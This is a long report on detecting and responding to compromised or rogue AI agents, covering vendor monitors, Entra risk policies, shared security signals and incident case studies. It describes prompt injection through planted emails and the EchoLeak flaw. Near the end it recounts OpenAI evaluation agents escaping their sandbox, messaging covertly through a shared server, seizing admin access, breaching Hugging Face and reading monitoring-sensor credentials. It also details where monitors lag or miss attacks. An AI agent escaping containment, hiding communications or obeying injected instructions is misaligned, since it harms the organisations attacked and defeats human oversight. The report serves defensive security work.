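Amazon's nearest equivalent is GuardDuty AI Protection, which AWS added to its Security Hub in July 2026. It analyses CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services, so customers don't have to change their agents. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists three findings, all low severity by default:

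- An account or key calls a model in an unusual way, for example from a new internet address.
- Someone sends a model unusually large amounts of text, possibly to run up the customer's bill.
- A user tries a direct prompt injection.

The first two compare activity with a baseline for each identity, much as Denning proposed in 1987. This might catch a thief who uses the billing agent's key from home, but it might miss a hijacked billing agent, because the agent would still call its usual model from its usual server.

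GuardDuty relies on a separate filter, Bedrock Guardrails, to detect the third kind, injection, and reports it only when the filter has flagged the prompt with high confidence. Customers who haven't turned on the filter get no such findings. The finding covers only direct injection, so it wouldn't cover the attack on the shop, where the thief planted instructions in an email.

Amazon's logs can also reveal changes to security posture. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, the basic GuardDuty plan can detect an unusual removal of guardrails or the disabling of model call logging. Either change would make later attacks harder to notice.

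### The kernel

Sysdig sells a monitor called AI Defense that records activity at the kernel. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the company reports that in early use it recorded about seven processes for every action an agent wrote in its log. The announcement leaves out which agents and tasks this covers. The figure suggests that an agent's log is a coarse record of what its machine did, but it isn't evidence that agents conceal actions, because one logged action can start several harmless processes. For example, a coding agent that logs "run the tests" may start a command shell, a test program and several helpers.

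AI Defense also collects data from the harness, the software around the model, to learn which tools the agent called and with what inputs. It can then compare this data with the kernel's records, which could expose a tool that someone has tampered with. Sysdig also makes sensible use of posture data in detection by considering what a credential can reach. It treats reading a test system's password as noise, but reading the production system's key as an incident.

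Sysdig's product can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it, and it kills the process if a forbidden action gets through. Killing the process won't recover a payment already sent. Sysdig claims that a rogue agent can't tamper with the kernel's record. That is plausible for an agent with ordinary user rights, but one with full control of the machine might be able to disable the sensor. The company also claims to cover agent platforms that its customers don't own. Customers normally can't install a kernel sensor on a provider's machines, so coverage there presumably relies on other data.

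### Comparing the three places

| Place and product | Sees | Misses | Can stop the action? | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call (Defender for Copilot Studio) | Messages, earlier results, proposed call | What a tool does once it starts; direct use of a stolen key | Yes, if the reply arrives within a second | A record of each block; some other providers also log messages |
| Hosting environment and cloud logs (Google) | Programs, scripts, requests to cloud services | Prompts, emails, ordinary-looking refunds | No, it reports findings | Findings, plus the cloud's audit logs |
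| Kernel and harness (Sysdig) | Processes and the agent's tool calls | Machines without a sensor; false claims in honest-looking requests | Often, if a policy forbids the action | Every session |

The products that inspect the most data also collect the most private information. Copilot Studio sends recent conversation with each proposed tool call, so a customer's complaint could go to the checking service several times during one task. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process and store this data in another region. CrowdStrike's product logs the latest message, the conversation history and the tool's inputs, including messages that it never analyses for attacks. CrowdStrike's customers can choose to log only metadata, such as which agent called which tool.

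Logging only metadata protects customers, but it leaves out the evidence a team needs to tell a hijacked agent from one that overstepped. Google's watcher processes its data in memory and discards it unless it finds an incident. If someone discovers a new attack in June, they can't search the discarded data from May for earlier cases. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text, with card numbers removed, for a few weeks and the metadata for longer.

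### What "over 98% accuracy" leaves out

The security company Straiker claims that its Defend AI product detects threats to agents with "over 98% accuracy" in under 300 milliseconds (Help Net Security, *Straiker enables visibility and runtime protection for enterprise AI agents*). The announcement describes the training data as millions of traces from AI laboratories and companies, but does not report the test set, attack frequency or false positive rate.

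Accuracy normally means the share of all cases, harmful and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly. At the retailer, where 10 sessions in 100,000 are attacks, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows what share of the test cases were attacks.

Knowing what share of Straiker's test cases were attacks isn't enough, because a buyer also needs the false positive rate. Suppose half were attacks. A score of 98% could then come from a detector that catches 96% of attacks and raises no false alarms, or from one that catches every attack and flags 4% of harmless sessions. Either would give the retailer 9 or 10 true alerts a day, but the second would add about 4,000 false ones.

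The buyer also needs to know how closely the test attacks resembled the training data. Fomin's probes did far worse on datasets they hadn't been trained on, and a monitor tested on traces from the customers who supplied its training data could have the same weakness. The claimed delay of 300 milliseconds fits within Copilot Studio's limit, but if that figure is an average, some checks could still take more than a second. Defend AI has a monitoring mode that only detects attacks, and a separate gateway for customers who want to block them.

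Several vendors recommend a trial before blocking anything. Microsoft advises customers to start its endpoint protection in audit mode to check its accuracy, and CrowdStrike suggests starting with policies that only report. Sysdig's policies start in alert mode. According to the commentator rodtrent, the default rule for agents managed through Microsoft's Agent 365 also only audits, and customers must write their own rules to block actions. Until customers change such defaults, the products log attacks without blocking them.

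A trial measures false alerts on the customer's own traffic. It can't measure misses, because nobody knows how many attacks went unflagged, so the customer should also plant harmless test instructions. Small companies will struggle to get a precise result, because checking for a false positive rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 harmless sessions. The retailer could collect those in a morning, but a shop with 100 sessions a day would need 300 days.

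### Outside tests

Small companies therefore depend more on outside tests, some of which vendors pay for. F5, which sells a product called AI Guardrails, hired the testing company SecureIQLab to test it against 19,679 adversarial cases, and advertises a "security score" of 98.36%. If that score is the share of attacks blocked, the product missed about 320. A score based only on attacks would not measure false alarms, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

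SecureIQLab has also designed a comparative test that no vendor commissioned. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios, eight of which test for false positives, so the results would be more useful to a buyer than a score on attacks alone. However, the test's three categories are the security of inputs, outputs and retrieved documents, so a good result wouldn't necessarily mean that a product can detect an improper refund.

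*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026) reports performance on harmless cases. Amazon's guardrails correctly passed 89.8% of them, the second-best result in the comparison, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety did worse. A false positive rate of about 10% would be far too high on ordinary traffic, but the test used borderline cases that reviewers had picked out of mostly harmful datasets. The figure is therefore better suited to comparing products than to predicting how many alerts a customer will get.

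Mozilla.ai tested open-source guardrail models on indirect injections and faulty tool calls. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports that some models showed promise on injections, but critical gaps remained in protecting tool calls. These results don't transfer directly to commercial products that receive more context.

In a white paper, NSS Labs proposes a wider framework for testing guardrails and argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests. SecurityBrief UK reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the paper. All three sell guardrails, so they have a commercial interest in the warning and the design of the tests.

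### How many organisations monitor their agents

Good figures on runtime visibility are scarce. Claw Times reports that only 21% of the 108 enterprises in a VentureBeat survey had runtime visibility into their agents' actions. Even if those enterprises were a random sample, the true share could be from about 13% to 29%. "Visibility" could also mean anything from keeping a log to checking every tool call.

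The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has published larger surveys, but companies that sell security for agents or their credentials backed them:

- Token Security commissioned a survey in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year, as Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports. Salivio (2026), in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, gives the sample as 418 responses.
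- Aembit commissioned a survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).
- Zenity was the partner for a survey of 445 IT and security professionals. Cloud Security Alliance reports that 47% had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or even days.

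The gap between 65% and 47% is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of organisations or defined an incident differently. Both also count only the incidents that respondents knew about, so a company that starts monitoring its agents may report more incidents even if its security has improved.

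## How a detection changes access and risk ratings in deployed systems

Blocking one tool call doesn't change what an agent may do next. If a checking service stops the $480 refund, the billing agent still has its refund tool, and the thief can try again with a better email. To change the agent's access, a company needs a system that keeps a risk level for each agent and checks it whenever the agent requests access. Microsoft Entra, a service companies use to manage accounts and sign-ins, can do this.

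### From an odd request to a blocked agent

An agent that wants to use a resource, such as a database, first asks Entra for an access token. This is a digital pass that Entra issues to one identity for one resource. A feature called ID Protection sets the agent's risk level, and another, Conditional Access, decides whether Entra issues the token. Suppose a thief has stolen the billing agent's credentials:

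1. ID Protection has built up a baseline of the billing agent's normal activity. The agent asks for access to the refund system many times a day and to nothing else.
2. The thief uses the agent's credentials to request access to the customer database. The agent has no authorisation for it, so the request fails.
3. ID Protection later records a detection and raises the agent's risk level to low, medium or high.
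4. The next time anyone uses this identity to request or renew a token, Conditional Access checks the risk level. If the company has a policy that blocks high-risk agents and the level is high, Entra refuses the token. The policy can cover other agents as well as databases and files.
5. An administrator finds the agent in a report of risky agents and decides whether to confirm the compromise, clear the alert or disable the agent.

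In May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections for agents:

- The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to access something it has no authorisation for.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whose account is already rated risky.
- Its activity fits an attack pattern known to Microsoft.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

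None of these descriptions mentions the text an agent reads or the parameters of its tool calls, so the $480 refund would probably not trigger a detection. The hijacked billing agent signs in normally to the refund system it always uses. The software vendor AdminDroid lists prompt injection among the ways an agent becomes high-risk in Entra, but an injection would affect the rating only if it led to unusual sign-ins or someone reported it.

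That report may be the most useful link between the two kinds of monitoring. If Defender blocks the refund, an administrator who reads the alert can select "confirm compromise" in Entra. This sets the agent's risk level to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. Detecting an attack made through text can therefore change the agent's access if a person reports it in Entra.

Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* advises companies to check that the Microsoft-managed policy that blocks high-risk agent identities is enabled. Without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely, even after ID Protection has flagged it. Companies can write their own policy instead, but Microsoft's template for one starts in report-only mode, so it blocks nothing until an administrator changes the setting.

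### How long the block takes

The thief keeps the billing agent's access until ID Protection has made its detection and the current token has expired, because Conditional Access normally applies the policy only when Entra issues or renews a token.

Microsoft classed all six detections as offline in May 2026. According to its general guide to risk detections, written mainly for people's accounts, an offline detection can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, while a real-time detection takes 5 to 10 minutes. The guide has no separate figure for agents, and many detections may arrive much sooner. But if a thief with the billing agent's credentials sent a $480 refund every ten minutes, they could send 288 refunds in 48 hours, worth about $138,000. If the token then remained valid for another hour, they could send six more.

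Microsoft explains that some resources support Continuous Access Evaluation, which can enforce certain changes in near real time without waiting for a token to expire. It doesn't speed up the detection itself.

Microsoft may have added faster detections since May. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party tracker of documentation changes, notes that the Conditional Access page now refers to "real-time risk information". That phrase covers people as well as agents, so it isn't good evidence that any agent detection has moved from offline to real time. AdminDroid also promises to block risky agents in real time. Entra can refuse a token as soon as an agent requests one, but the risk level behind the refusal may be based on something the agent did the day before.

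Entra's loop is therefore better suited to prolonged attacks, such as the use of stolen credentials, than to a single fraudulent refund. The shop still needs an inline check for the refund.

### Agents that use a person's access

The policy in the example works because the billing agent signs in as itself, which many agents don't do. Suppose Maria in the shop's accounts department has an assistant that reads her email and files with her permissions. Entra issues the assistant's tokens to Maria and records the assistant as the application making the request. Microsoft says policies here apply to the user and not directly to the agent. If a planted instruction hijacks the assistant, a policy against high-risk agents won't stop the assistant from using Maria's access.

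| How the agent gets access | Does a policy on high-risk agent identities apply? |
|---|---|
| With its own agent identity | Yes |
| On behalf of a signed-in user | No, but policies on the user do |
| Through a user account created for the agent | No, the company needs a parallel policy for these accounts |
| With an API key that bypasses Entra | No, and no other Conditional Access policy does either |

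The shop could block Maria instead, but that would lock out both her and every other agent that works for her. Risk does pass from Maria to her agents. If ID Protection already rates her account as risky, it also records a detection for an agent that signs in on her behalf.

A user account created for an agent can have a mailbox, join chats and attend meetings like a colleague, so an attacker who controls it can write to staff who have reason to trust it. Microsoft provides a separate policy for these accounts.

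Some agents had no agent identity until recently. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft began letting customers migrate older Copilot Studio agents to agent identities on 24 August 2026, and started migrating them automatically in September. A company that turned on the policy earlier in the year may have left many of its agents uncovered.

### Blocking as the only response

A person whose sign-in looks odd can continue by proving who they are, for instance with a code on their phone, or by choosing a new password, but agents usually have no phone or interactive session. Microsoft says the device, location and multifactor signals used to judge people are also missing when an agent requests a token, so the decision depends mostly on the risk level. According to Microsoft Tech Community, the controls for agents are very limited compared with those for users, and Microsoft's agent-risk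 templates simply block access.

This is too crude for the large retailer. In the earlier calculation, after one alert at the support agent, holding large refunds was better than halting the billing agent, because the chance of a hijack there was only 7%. Entra's templates have no option to hold a refund, so the retailer would have to build that into the refund tool and keep Entra's block for stronger evidence.

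The retailer can at least set different thresholds, such as blocking the billing agent at medium risk and the support agent only at high risk. Companies can apply policies to groups of agents by labelling them or by selecting the blueprint (a shared template) they came from. But the three risk levels aren't probabilities, so the retailer can't weigh "medium" directly against the harm of a delayed refund. It would first need to record how often medium alerts turned out to be real.

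### Posture ratings in Defender

Microsoft Defender instead rates agents by their access to sensitive data and the routes an attacker might take to reach them, according to Microsoft's January 2026 description. One example route starts at an interface exposed to the internet and ends at an agent that can read a store of confidential files.

Defender also checks which tools an agent combines to judge its exposure to indirect prompt injection. An agent that reads outside content and can change a database is more dangerous than one that only reads. If such an agent acts with little supervision, Defender recommends adding human approval. Defender also gives coordinator agents extra attention. The shop's support agent would warrant a flag because it reads email from strangers, and the coordinator would warrant one because it directs other agents.

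All these inputs describe the agent's setup. Microsoft doesn't list runtime alerts among them, so its account gives no evidence that five blocked attacks on the support agent in one week would raise the agent's posture rating. Microsoft does combine alerts in a related risk score for human users. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, another page of the documentation tracker, describes this score as calculated from Entra, Defender and other products, but doesn't extend it to agents.

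Keeping two ratings lets the shop clear an alert without hiding the weakness that the attack exposed. Entra's risk level estimates whether someone has compromised the agent, while the posture rating covers how easily someone could do so and how much harm would follow. Suppose the shop catches the thief's $480 request, ends the session and finds no malicious note in the support agent's memory. The agent's risk level should then return to normal, but its posture rating should rise and stay high until the shop caps refunds, because the attack has shown that a stranger's email can bring the agent close to paying out money.

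### Whether posture should inform detection

Vendors have begun to sell products that combine runtime detection with security posture management. Help Net Security's *Zenity advances context-aware security for AI agents* reports Zenity's claim to be the first to combine posture, runtime behaviour and threat signals in a real-time view of risk. Zenity says its product tracks changes to permissions and connections as they happen, rather than through periodic scans, and analyses chains of interactions across sessions. It then groups related findings to help security teams find agents that are both exposed and behaving oddly.

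This would help the retailer decide which of two similar alerts to investigate first. An alert on an agent that can reach the refund tool is more urgent than one on an agent that can only draft replies. But Zenity's announcement includes no test results, and it describes giving a security team better information, not automatically changing an agent's permissions.

Rozen (2026), in *AI-SPM Tools for Attack Detection*, objects that products usually send information in only one direction. They use runtime data to rank posture findings, for example by moving a permission that an agent actually uses up the list. He thinks the more important flow is from posture to detection, because a detector can't recognise a departure from an agent's job without a description of that job. He identifies four kinds of posture information that could supply one:

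- **Unused permissions.** If an agent has write access to a database but has only ever read from it, its first write should raise an alert.
- **Normal behaviour.** An agent that usually reads 50 records an hour and suddenly reads 5,000 is using the same permission in a very different way.
- **An inventory of what runs.** A program or model that isn't in the inventory shouldn't appear on the agent's machine.
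- **The chain of identities.** A record of the accounts and roles through which an agent normally gets access makes it easier to notice when the agent takes on a new role.

Rozen considers the first use of a previously unused permission the strongest of the four signals. His example is an analytics agent that reads the same three tables for four months and then queries a table of customers' personal data. The example is persuasive, but the obvious response to a permission nobody uses is to remove it. The alert is mainly useful for permissions an agent rarely needs, such as access to last year's accounts at tax time, and the first use of those may well be legitimate. If each of a company's 1,000 agents properly uses some permission for the first time once every three months, the rule will produce about 11 false alerts a day. Rozen gives no measured error rates.

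This rule would also miss the $480 theft, since the billing agent issues refunds all day. A profile of normal behaviour might catch it if the profile includes the accounts that receive the money. Rozen recommends observing for two to four weeks before relying on such a profile. But if a thief is already stealing during those weeks, the detector will learn to treat the thefts as normal.

His claim that almost nothing on the market sends posture information to detectors is also too strong. Sysdig's product already treats the reading of a password as more serious when the password opens a production system. Still, his test for a company's own tools seems worth running. The security team matches each posture finding to the alert that would show someone exploiting it, and each alert to the posture finding that explains why it matters. At the shop, the path from email to refunds should have a matching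 alert for refunds that began with a stranger's message. If that alert doesn't exist, the team has found a gap in its detection before the thief exploits it.

### Sharing a risk signal between companies

A risk level in Entra affects only resources that rely on Entra for access. If the shop's payments go through an outside company with its own sign-in system, a hijacked billing agent would keep its access there unless someone told the company to revoke it.

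Even before AI agents, a service that relied on another company to sign its users in traditionally received no further information from that company after the login, although sessions can last for days or weeks. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains standards for online identity, announced final versions of three specifications meant to fix this. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, such as a revoked session or a changed risk level. RISC covers changes to accounts.

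The system that sends an event is the transmitter, and the system that gets it is the receiver. The transmitter signs each event, so the receiver can check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. If a detector caught the support agent as it passed the thief's request to the coordinator, the event might contain this information (the layout and field names here are simplified):

```
event ID:    A-301
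sender:      the shop's detection service
subject:     support agent, session 5512
event:       risk level changed
old level:   low
new level:   high
reason:      refund request doesn't match order 7731
time:        14:02:07
signature:   (the sender's digital signature)
```

The specifications standardise the message, but each receiver still chooses its own response. A sensible set of responses would be:

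- **The identity service** ends session 5512, refuses it any new tokens, and sends a "session revoked" event to the email system and the order database.
- **The order database** discards its stored record that session 5512 may look up orders, and rejects further requests from it.
- **The coordinator's software** holds every task that came from session 5512, including the $480 refund, and continues with the others. Ordinary code should do this, because the coordinator's model may already have read the thief's text.
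- **The payment company** holds any refund that began in session 5512, if it can find one.

The payment company has the hardest job because it deals with the billing agent and doesn't know about the support agent or its session. It can connect the event to the $480 only if the refund request includes a reference to the session where the task began. Without that reference, it must either ignore the event or hold every refund from the billing agent.

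The event also has to arrive in time. If the billing agent pays two seconds after the support agent sends the task, and the event takes three seconds to arrive, the payment company will receive the warning after the money has gone.

The OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that have adopted these protocols, but the protocols are general identity standards, so adoption doesn't show that these companies exchange events about AI agents. The maintainers hadn't settled how agents fit in when they finished the specifications. In a working-group discussion recorded in *Call notes* (Tulshibagwale, 2025), George Fletcher, an identity specialist, asked how a system would revoke an agent's session, what should trigger this, and what harm it might do. He thought the group might need to define new events for agents. Another member wanted events to identify the person an agent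 was working for, which would help in Maria's case.

### What a recipient would have to do

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, gives more specific instructions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to apply existing identity standards, including Shared Signals, to agents. Its six authors work for companies that include OpenAI, AWS and Okta.

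This IETF draft allows any participant, whether an agent, a tool or another service, to subscribe to security events. It recommends that a recipient that learns of a relevant change reduce access, for example by ending sessions, discarding stored tokens, removing privileges or rechecking its policy. It requires the recipient to enforce a revocation "without undue delay" and to stop using any token or stored decision that is no longer valid.

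The strict duty therefore begins only when a notice arrives, and a service can avoid notices by not subscribing. The payment company could then keep accepting the billing agent's old token until it expires without breaking that rule. "Undue delay" is also open to interpretation. A minute may be reasonable for access to a product catalogue but far too long for refunds.

Short-lived credentials reduce the dependence on subscriptions. Kasselman and colleagues recommend them, with the issuing system assessing the agent's posture at every renewal. The assessment can affect whether the agent gets a new credential, what it permits and how long it lasts. If credentials last ten minutes and the issuer refuses renewal once it is notified that the support agent is at high risk, the agent loses access within ten minutes of the notification, or after about five on average. Access ends even at services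 that never receive the event, as long as they enforce the expiry time. More frequent renewals cut the delay but make every agent more dependent on the issuer being available.

Posture has a narrower meaning in the draft than in Defender. The draft's examples are mostly evidence about the software and the machine, such as whether anyone has altered the agent's code. An unaltered support agent running on an approved server would pass this assessment while it followed the instructions in the thief's email. To catch this, the issuer would also need the detector's alert.

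The draft's logging rules would make a detection easier to follow up. For each access decision, the log must record the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action and any risk level that influenced the decision. It must also record each revocation and its cause. If all logs for a task shared a reference number, the shop could trace the $480 request from the email to the payment company.

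These rules are not yet a finished standard. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the draft's record. The group may still strengthen, weaken or drop any of the rules.

### Many sessions behind one identity

The retailer's support agent handles 100,000 sessions a day. If all the sessions use one agent identity, they share one risk level in Entra. Blocking the agent because of one malicious email would also stop every honest customer's session. With about 69 new sessions starting each minute, a half-hour block would delay more than 2,000.

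Shared credentials make the problem worse. If the support agent and a stock-checking agent use the same service account, an alert doesn't show which agent caused it, and revoking the account stops both. An outside company also can't tell agents apart when they share an API key. Kasselman and colleagues would assign each agent exactly one identifier, and they regard fixed API keys as unsuitable for identifying agents.

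*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from August by an Anthropic employee, builds on this approach for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent an identifier that it can never assign to another agent. This should prevent a new agent from inheriting a deleted agent's risk history, and it would let a receiver block one agent instead of everything the customer runs. It would separate the retailer's sessions only if the retailer runs them as separate agents. If one agent serves all the retailer's customers, the event still needs a session number, which every receiver must track.

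### Whether to believe the sender

As with signed entries in an agent's memory, a valid signature on an event doesn't show that the event is true, since every false alert from the retailer's detector would also have a valid signature.

Companies can also mean different things by "high". In Microsoft's guide to people's accounts, a high risk level means strong confidence that an account is compromised. Google's findings use "high" for how serious the event would be. A receiver that treated the two as the same might shut down an agent over a serious but unlikely problem. It would do better to record how often each sender's "high" events prove real. If 47 of the last 100 from the retailer's detector were real, the payment company could treat the next one as roughly a 47% chance of an attack and hold large refunds before considering stronger action.

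An attacker who takes control of a transmitter could revoke every agent's access at once, or report that a hijacked agent is now at low risk. The false report may be more dangerous because nobody will complain about it. Receivers could limit the damage by acting quickly on events that reduce access but requiring stronger evidence before restoring it, though this would also slow recovery from false alerts.

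A lack of alerts is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the detection service has found nothing or that its connection to the payment company has failed. The company should test the connection regularly and lower its refund limits if the tests fail.

### Restoring access after a false alert

An administrator who finds that an Entra alert was false can choose "Confirm safe" or "Dismiss risk". "Confirm safe" removes the risk level and tells ID Protection to avoid flagging similar activity in future. "Dismiss risk" closes the alert, but ID Protection will continue to flag similar activity. If the billing agent triggered the alert by reading the customer database for a legitimate audit, confirming the activity as safe may make it easier for a thief to read the same database later without an alert. Dismissing the risk keeps that protection, but the agent may be blocked again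 during the next audit.

Someone has to make this choice before work can resume. For people's accounts, Microsoft keeps medium and high risk levels until someone resolves or dismisses them, while low levels expire after six months. If agents follow the same rule, a falsely blocked agent will stay blocked until an administrator notices. Suppose the retailer confirmed a compromise after each of the detector's 19 alerts a day and took half an hour to clear each one. If none of the blocks overlapped, the support agent would be unavailable for nine and a half hours a day. The ten false alerts would account for five of those hours.

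Microsoft also lets an agent's sponsor, a person responsible for it, disable the agent but not turn it back on, according to the tracker's summary of the documentation. An owner or administrator has to do that. This prevents a sponsor from hastily restoring a dangerous agent, but it means the organization needs someone with the right role available at weekends.

Recovery is harder once the alert has reached other companies. The detection service can send another event that lowers the support agent's risk level, but this doesn't restart the sessions that receivers have ended or repeat the tasks they have dropped. The coordinator needs to check the current state of each order before it retries the tasks it held, because it may otherwise refund a customer whom an employee has already refunded manually.

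Kasselman and colleagues explain how a recipient should cut access after a signal but don't give a procedure for restoring it. Their rule that logs must record the cause of each revocation would provide a starting point. Suppose alert A-301 was false, but the payment company has also lowered the billing agent's refund limit because of a separate alert, A-302, which nobody has investigated yet. A correction that names A-301 would let the company release the refund it held because of that alert and leave the lower limit in place. If the company's log records only that the billing agent was "high risk", the company can't tell which restriction to lift.

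## What incident reports show about detection and the changes that followed

The best evidence on how quickly companies detect incidents comes from a handful of reports from 2025 and 2026, most written by the companies involved. Some incidents involved an attacker who used an agent or its credentials, while in others agents went beyond what their operators had authorised without any attacker being involved.

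### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection relies on tokens. In August 2025, a thief used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts to at least 8 to 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

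The thief didn't need to hijack the chat agent, so a monitor that read only Drift's conversations would have had nothing to flag. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs, which survived even though the thief deleted the export jobs. Larsen and colleagues list connections from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and from unusual software such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A detector with a profile of Drift's normal connections might have flagged these on the first day. The investigators don't say who noticed the theft or what signal alerted them.

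Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security company Field Effect. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. Customers lost their Drift connection even if the thief had not used it. Revoking all the tokens at once seems reasonable, since checking hundreds of customers individually would have given the thief more time.

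The first response still missed some of the stolen tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the main revocation, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

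Revoking Drift's tokens also did not invalidate the passwords and cloud keys in the stolen records. Each customer had to find and replace those itself. A risk estimate that returned to normal once Drift was disconnected would have been too low for any system those credentials could still open.

### Misuse that the model's provider noticed

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic first detected as suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The group behind it, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Anthropic's model, Claude, as its own attacking agent, so the agent was doing what its user wanted.

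In such a case, the model's provider can examine the requests sent to the model, while a victim sees only the resulting activity on its network. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and added classifiers to detect similar misuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic gives a date for the detection but not for the start of the campaign, so it is unknown how long the campaign ran before it was detected.

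Banning an account stops all its sessions at once, but the group could open new accounts or switch to another model. If it runs an open model on its own machines, no provider can notice.

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which became public in June 2025, and reported that it had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows that indirect prompt injection could work against a widely used product, but it has no detection time because the researchers found it by testing.

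### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI measures its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym, which it runs in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. In July 2026, agents in these evaluations reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them solve their assigned tasks, though nobody had told them to attack the platform.

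In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI lists several earlier signs of trouble:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
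- **5 July:** After the server failed under heavy use, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online the next day.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the routes to the internet that it knew about, but agents got through by another route shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server had come online.

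Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, the detector worked and the responders found the right cause, so a more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome. The problem was the decision that followed, though that is easier to judge in hindsight. Agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to scan networks, so a scan alone is weak evidence of trouble. A rule about permitted targets would have been more useful, because OpenAI's own research network was outside the exercise.

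According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance in early July, although other staff had seen agents using it weeks earlier.

### Two companies investigating the same breach

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Over the next two days, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network and its staff messaging service. They accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to the evaluations, according to Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

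Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. According to the blogger Dubach, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they got in. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

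During the investigation, safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack logs because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours, which it says would usually take days. A security team could avoid the delay of switching models mid-investigation by choosing and testing such a model beforehand.

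When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but did not know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, more than eight days after the agents had first obtained data from Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the company's internal identity systems.

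That alert came from an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI reports played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to discover the breach. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Standard revocation messages couldn't have alerted OpenAI earlier, because Hugging Face didn't know which company to notify.

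OpenAI began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took control of one of the machines hosting the software server. An agent with these credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring tool, so a longer delay could also make the tool's records less reliable.

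Some of the agents on 19 July had regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in storage. The risk rating for that storage should stay high until someone has cleaned it, as it should for an agent's memory that contains a poisoned note.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and sharply reduced network access from its research environment. It also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the breach. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives.

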